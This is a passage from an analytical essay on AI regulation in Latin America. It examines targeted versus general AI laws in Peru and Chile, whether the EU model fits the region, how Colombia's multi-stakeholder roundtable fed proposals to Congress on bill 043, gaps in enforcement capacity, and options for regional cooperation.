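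Peru has nine laws centred on AI, the most in the region according to Mejía. If Law 31814 is the only general one, the ratio of special to general laws is eight to one, but with so few laws this could be due to chance. If one drew nine instruments at random from the region's special and general ones, at most one would be general about 22 per cent of the time.

Answering the question requires approval rates by type, but the published totals for 2026 do not split the 113 approvals this way. In the 2025 figures, Gutiérrez and colleagues put the approval rate at 6 per cent for central instruments, 15 per cent for complementary ones and 37 per cent for incidental ones. Rules with less AI content seem to pass more often, though this may be partly because decrees and resolutions often enter the database already approved. The 2025 version also put general and targeted AI rules together in the central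 group. If both kinds had the same approval rate and the mix of types matched that of 2026, about 16 of the group's 22 approvals would be targeted rules, so only a number clearly above 16 would suggest that targeted rules pass more often than general ones. The team codes both type and status, and could answer the question with a table of bills by type, status and year of filing.

Chile is considering both a general AI bill and a narrower one on realistic digital imitations of people. In June 2026 the lawyer Patricia Silberman told Deslandes that the narrower bill did not seem to be among the new government's priorities. In July, deputies approved what appears to be the same bill in general, with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026)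 reported the Chamber's approval in August. The bill creates a right to "digital integrity" that protects a person's image, body and voice, and lets heirs act if someone recreates a dead relative without permission. This is good evidence that a narrow bill can win broad support without being a government priority. But the general AI bill has also reached the Senate, so the narrower one is not yet ahead.

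Targeted rules can also pass easily but work poorly. Chile's labour inspectors have apparently not used their power over algorithms since 2022. Smart found that Argentine bills to punish deepfakes and similar abuses often lacked safeguards for victims or any means of prevention. Gutiérrez and Hurtado acknowledge that targeted rules do not make general frameworks irrelevant. The best argument for targeted rules is that they are easier to design and correct, whether or not they pass more often.

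### Does the European model suit the region?

Some lawyers see the European model as a natural fit. Jose Luis Ambrosy, a lawyer in Santiago, told Deslandes that the region has so far followed the EU. Silberman added that the region's data protection and cybersecurity rules are already closer to Europe's than to those of the United States. This is a serious reply to Gutiérrez, because where courts and companies already work with European-style data protection law, part of the supporting context exists and a new right to contest automated decisions would not feel foreign.

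In *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say*, Caitlin Andrews reports that a panel at a 2025 privacy conference took the opposite view. Javeria Sepulveda, a Chilean lawyer, argued that people trust their governments less than Europeans do and may not welcome state monitoring of AI. She also said that regulators still building their capacity would struggle with the Act's several levels of enforcement. Mariano Peruzzotti, an Argentine lawyer, said that companies accept strict rules to stay in Europe but might take their investment out of a smaller market. He preferred to amend existing laws. Pomares similarly argues that a region without the EU's "institutional density" cannot simply copy its model.

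The argument from market size is weaker than it looks. A multinational that already complies in Europe can reuse much of its paperwork in Chile, so a similar law there would cost it little. The burden would fall mainly on local firms that do not sell to Europe. The argument from capacity is stronger, and Diego Alvarez of Niubox offered the panel a way to refine it. Countries whose data protection laws came after the GDPR have more to build on than those with older laws, so the danger of mimicry varies within the region.

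The two camps are also partly predicting different things, namely what legislators will write and what authorities will manage to enforce. Peru adopted a simplified version of Europe's risk levels a few months after the panel, but left impact assessments voluntary for companies. This fits the forecast in *The Rise of AI Authorities* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) of broad laws inspired by Europe that local capacity, budgets and politics then reshape. In Chile, politics has mattered most so far. Lincolao's stated objection to the 2024 text is that it favours prevention over investment.

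Smart criticises Argentine bills for mirroring UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the EU Act without adapting them to local institutions. In his UNESCO brief, Gutiérrez treats the spread of the recommendation's principles into national laws as a sign of its influence. His warning about copying rules should apply to these principles too, since they change little if no one applies them.

Europe's delays strengthen the case for caution. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as recruitment to December 2027 at the latest. Mejía noted that slow work on technical standards had been one reason for the delay. A country that copied the duties now would hold companies to requirements that even European specialists have not finished defining. Peru plans to rely on an international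 standard that is already available, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages AI and does not establish whether a particular hiring system is accurate or fair.

Because of the delays, there are no results yet to show whether the most demanding part of the European model works, so lawmakers cannot follow Gutiérrez's advice to learn from how foreign rules perform. Peru, whose last duties start in September 2030, has time to watch what happens in Europe and adjust its decree. Chile's senators will not have that evidence if they vote on their bill in the coming months.

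## Participation, enforcement and regional cooperation

A bill that suits its country can still fail because too few people helped write it, or because nobody can enforce it. Gutiérrez's advice on participation draws on his experience with Colombia's multi-stakeholder roundtable (*mesa de trabajo multiactor*), which he and Sandra Ortiz of the Universidad Externado have coordinated since October 2023. The roundtable brings together officials, legislators, companies, academics and civil society to discuss how to regulate AI.

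### Inside Colombia's roundtable

Gutiérrez wants AI law to draw on the experience of non-experts as well as the views of experts. He explained this at the roundtable's fourth session in May 2024, according to the minutes, *Cuarta Mesa Multi-Actor sobre Regulación de IA en Colombia* (Universidad de los Andes, 2024). Sixty people attended in person, from all three branches of government, companies, trade associations, universities and civil society. Short talks on Colombian regulation, the EU AI Act and two Senate bills left about two hours for discussion. Participants were to vote on nine possible topics, discuss the three or four most popular in groups, and report what they agreed. Under the Chatham House Rule, they could use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

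Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a submission to Congress that Gutiérrez compiled, reports twelve sessions and more than 500 participants up to November 2025. The second session, on intellectual property, drew 21 people. The sixth, on democracy, drew more than 50 in person and 258 online. Other sessions covered the courts, human rights, education and the government's national AI policy.

One good reason to invite non-experts is that workers may know about a harmful system long before it appears in a public register. Trade unions and artists attended the tenth session, on employment, where one group described constant monitoring by algorithms and pressure to work faster as new sources of stress. At the next session, another group addressed the same concerns in a proposed chapter for the government's AI bill.

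Most of the sectors listed in the submission consist of organisations with a professional interest in AI law, such as ministries, law firms, technology companies and copyright societies. Members of the public could watch several sessions online, which is a weaker form of participation than sitting in a group that drafts proposals. It is hard to tell from these lists how many participants had been affected by an AI system.

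Open participation also leaves gaps in technical work. When participants in the eleventh session split into groups to examine the bill chapter by chapter, nobody signed up for the chapter on definitions. Yet Gutiérrez and Hurtado advise legislators to write the definition of an AI system in dialogue with the technical community. Organisers probably have to recruit specialists for a chapter like this instead of waiting for volunteers.

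### Did the proposals reach the bill?

The eleventh session, on 29 October 2025, was the first at which participants worked only on proposals for Congress. They discussed bill 043 of 2025, the government's general, risk-based AI bill. More than 200 people registered and 135 were online at the start, but only 35 stayed until the end, almost four hours later. Eight groups each worked for about an hour and a half and had up to five minutes to present their results.

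Gutiérrez compiled the proposals article by article, using the AI model Claude to help group them. He marked each as a group's consensus or an individual's view. "Consensus" here means agreement within a working group, not among all 500 people who had attended over the years.

Five weeks after the session, on 3 December, two legislators filed the committee report that Congress needed before it could debate the bill. The submission compares their text with the roundtable's main proposals:

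| Subject | Roundtable | Committee report |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authority | A new, autonomous and specialised body | The science ministry, as in the original bill |
| Banned practices | A closed list, adapted to Colombia | No change to the original article |
| Fines | A limit that rises with a company's revenue | A limit of 3,000 monthly minimum wages |
| Start of duties | Different dates according to risk | No phased start |
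| New chapters | Gender equality, mental health, and democracy and elections | None of the three |
| Definitions | Clearer terms and roles, from individual proposals | Separate definitions for developers, providers, implementers and users |

Only the last row shows much agreement. The report also corrected a term in the article on principles, as the roundtable had wanted. These overlaps are weak evidence of influence, because the roundtable sent its submission to Congress on 26 March 2026, almost four months after the legislators filed their report. The legislators may have heard about the discussion some other way, but they could not have used the finished document.

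The delay was avoidable. Gutiérrez kept the proposal form open until 19 March, which let the bankers' association and Bogotá's citizen oversight office comment. A full record is useful, but a two-page letter in November with the main objections would have reached the legislators before they filed. President Gustavo Petro had asked Congress in September to treat the bill as urgent, so there was reason to expect a short timetable.

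Roundtable participants agreed most widely that the science ministry should not be the national AI authority. The legislators defended their choice of the ministry in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025), arguing that Colombian institutions differ greatly in their ability to regulate and that putting technical guidance in one ministry would make it more consistent. This is a reasonable argument for central coordination, but it doesn't address the demand for autonomy, because a ministry that promotes AI may be reluctant to stop a project it has supported.

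The roundtable's alternative would also have been difficult. A new authority needs money and staff, and under Colombia's constitution Congress can create a national agency only if the government proposes or backs it. If the government had refused, legislators could have left technical guidance with the ministry and given decisions on fines to an existing supervisor.

### What became of Colombia's AI bills

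Bill 043 lapsed on 19 June 2026 without a vote, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*. A Colombian bill carries over into the next legislative year only if it has had its first debate, and this one had not. As a result, neither the roundtable's proposals nor the legislators' changed the law.

Bill 043 was the government's second attempt to regulate AI. In December 2024, at the roundtable's seventh session, Gutiérrez asked Senator Sonia Bernal why no public body had filed an AI bill when the president kept calling for regulation (Universidad de los Andes, *Séptima Mesa Multiactor sobre la trascendencia de la Comisión Accidental Bicameral*, 2024). Five months later, the science and technology ministers filed bill 442, with Bernal among the co-authors (Senado de la República). Crediting the roundtable with the bill would be too generous, since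 the government was already preparing a national AI policy. Bill 442 also lapsed, about a year before bill 043 did.

At the seventh session, Bernal described a commission of ten senators and six representatives that she had proposed to combine competing bills. She counted about 14 AI bills in Congress and feared a patchwork of laws. By March 2026, Gutiérrez's database listed 28 pending bills that dealt with AI. The two counts may use different criteria, but the commission clearly did not stop legislators from filing their own bills. One of the bills Bernal mentioned, a short amendment on impersonation with AI, became Law 2502. Gutiérrez and Hurtado note that the Constitutional Court upheld it in July 2026.

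Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, reports that the technology industry's association had asked Congress to shelve bill 043, arguing that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4 per cent of those use AI. This is a weak objection to a risk-based bill that would have placed light duties on most everyday uses. It also has little bearing on banks, large employers or the police, whose systems can affect many people even if few small firms use AI. But the request shows that companies could press their case outside the roundtable. Groups without lobbyists depend more on such meetings, so they lose more when the proposals arrive late.

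Legislators introduced at least three new general bills within a month of the failure, according to an article in Revista Raya. Lozano, who also wrote that article, counted two in early October, one in each chamber. The lawyer Sergio Michelsen explained in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) that any new bill has to start from the first debate. A bill normally needs four debates, so Colombia very probably still had no general AI law at the start of December.

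One of the new texts, bill 025 of 2026, largely repeats bill 043, according to another lawyer whom Semana consulted. Many of the roundtable's comments on particular articles should therefore still apply, and this time they could reach the committee before it reports. However, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, a third lawyer, expected President Abelardo de la Espriella's new government not to support the text as it stands.

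### Who would enforce the rules?

Gutiérrez argues that legislators have to prepare for implementation and build the capacity for it, as well as set regulatory aims. He and Hurtado recommend giving supervisors legal powers, a budget and skilled staff, and deciding which authority acts when several are responsible.

In Peru, the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation is in charge of AI policy but cannot inspect or punish companies. It checks what public bodies do and reports to the comptroller. Supervision of companies therefore falls to several other bodies, including the data protection authority, the cybercrime police and Indecopi, the agency for competition and intellectual property.

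Suppose software wrongly rejects a job applicant in Lima. The secretariat may understand the AI rules best, but it has no power over the employer. The data protection authority could examine how the company used the applicant's data, and the labour authorities might handle a discrimination complaint. Each body could reasonably assume that another is responsible for the central question of whether the software works properly.

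Dividing supervision this way has advantages because sector authorities know their industries and already have inspectors. Gutiérrez and Hurtado ask for better coordination and do not insist on a single AI regulator. It might be enough for the job applicant if one authority had to receive the complaint and could require the others to help.

Chile has the opposite problem, because its labour inspectors have a power over platforms' algorithms but have apparently never used it. There are at least two possible reasons. Inspectors can act only after a complaint, and a delivery rider may not know that an algorithm caused a drop in pay. If that is the reason, inspectors should be able to open cases themselves. Or inspectors may lack the skills to examine the software, in which case the agency needs analysts or outside help. Changing the law without first finding out the reason could leave the power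 unused.

Public bodies may also struggle to identify the systems they are supposed to supervise. When Chile's transparency council surveyed government algorithms, some agencies reported simple automated procedures as AI. A supervisor that relied on such reports would waste time on harmless tools and might miss more important systems.

Participation can add to this problem, because each group tends to ask for new duties without having to pay for them. One group at the eleventh session agreed on a compulsory register for software that contains AI, public reports of incidents, and regular audits for bias, with supervisors carrying out some of the audits. Each idea is sensible, but together they would require a large staff. Organisers could ask each group to rank its proposals and estimate their cost.

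Even a well-staffed authority can struggle to deter large companies if its maximum fine is low. Colombia's bill caps fines at 3,000 monthly minimum wages, which is about 4.3 billion pesos, or roughly US$1 million, at the 2025 rate. A fine of that size could ruin a small company, but a global technology firm might treat it as an ordinary expense.

### Protecting people before the capacity exists

One objection to Gutiérrez's advice is that people need protection now, and some countries may not have strong supervisors for decades. Waiting can also be self-defeating, because a finance ministry has little reason to fund inspectors for duties that do not exist, while a law can create pressure to hire them.

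This is a strong argument against delaying all regulation, which Gutiérrez and Hurtado do not propose. They want the plan to include capacity, so that a law does not create the false sense of security they warn against.

Legislatures would do better to start with rules that need little specialist supervision. For example, a customer or journalist can check compliance with Chile's disclosure rules for chatbots and dynamic prices without seeing any code. Criminal penalties for impersonation can rely on existing prosecutors and courts, though investigators may need technical help. Audits of hiring software are much harder, so a legislature could postpone them while it funds the people who will do them.

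Existing institutions may also offer more protection than legislators realise. One roundtable contributor pointed out that a joint directive from Colombia's ombudsman and inspector general, which followed a 2025 Constitutional Court ruling, may already require some of the impact assessments in bill 043. If so, enforcing the directive would help people sooner than waiting for another general bill.

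Delaying duties only works if the authorities use the time to prepare to supervise them. Unless the law changes, Peru's secretariat will still be unable to inspect companies when the last duties start in 2030. Each delayed duty should therefore come with a date by which a named authority has the staff and powers to supervise it.

### From regional declarations to shared capacity

Smaller countries may never be able to afford a full team of AI auditors, so they have good reason to cooperate. Governments in the region have issued declarations on AI in Santiago in 2023, Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024, and Santo Domingo in June 2026. The Santiago declaration started work towards an intergovernmental council on AI, and the Montevideo meeting produced a roadmap for 2024 and 2025. The Cartagena declaration focused more on education and building AI industries.

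Gutiérrez's test for national laws also applies to these summits, although he and Hurtado do not discuss the summits in their August report. The declarations are political commitments, so a government faces no penalty for ignoring them. A regional council would need its own staff and money to do more than organise meetings. It would also need member states to report on what they had done, and someone to check the reports.

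A shared technical team would be more useful than another statement of principles. It could help Chile's labour inspectors examine a delivery platform, then use what it had learned when a Peruvian authority investigated the same company. Governments would not have to give a regional body the power to impose penalties, but they would still need to agree on how to handle confidential data and who pays for the team.

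At the July 2026 webinar, Zaror suggested that each country start by mapping its dependence on foreign technology across the whole AI supply chain, from data centres and cloud services to data, models, applications and skilled workers. This would show where the country is strong and where it needs more control. Gutiérrez and Hurtado include her suggestion among their seven considerations, and add that the map could reveal opportunities for regional cooperation. In Chile, a Senate bill on digital sovereignty aims to preserve the country's freedom to make decisions despite technological and geopolitical risks.

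The proposal matters for enforcement. A public hospital might use software from a local company that runs on an American model in a foreign data centre. A national supervisor can give the hospital orders, but the records the supervisor needs may belong to a provider abroad. A map would show this problem before a patient complained, so the hospital could demand access to the records when negotiating the contract.

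Mapping also takes resources, and it would be limited by the same lack of published information as the rest of Gutiérrez's programme. Governments could begin with their own purchases, since they can require suppliers to name the models and cloud services they use. Knowing about a dependence doesn't remove it, however. A national data centre, for example, gives a country little independence if the chips and models still come from abroad. For some services, a second foreign supplier may offer more security at a lower price.

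A harmonised regional framework would go further than either proposal. It could let a company prepare one set of documents for several countries, and it would give small states more weight in negotiations with large technology firms. Authorities would also find it easier to share evidence, because a system classed as high-risk in one country would be classed the same way in the others. Gutiérrez and Hurtado recommend cooperation but do not call for a common law.

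Their caution makes sense for now, because Colombia has no general AI law, Chile is rewriting its bill and Peru's decree may not bind companies. A single regional law would have to suit all three, and countries with weak supervisors could copy it as uncritically as they might copy a European one. Shared definitions and a common format for reporting incidents would be easier to agree on, and would be useful even to countries that never adopt the same law.
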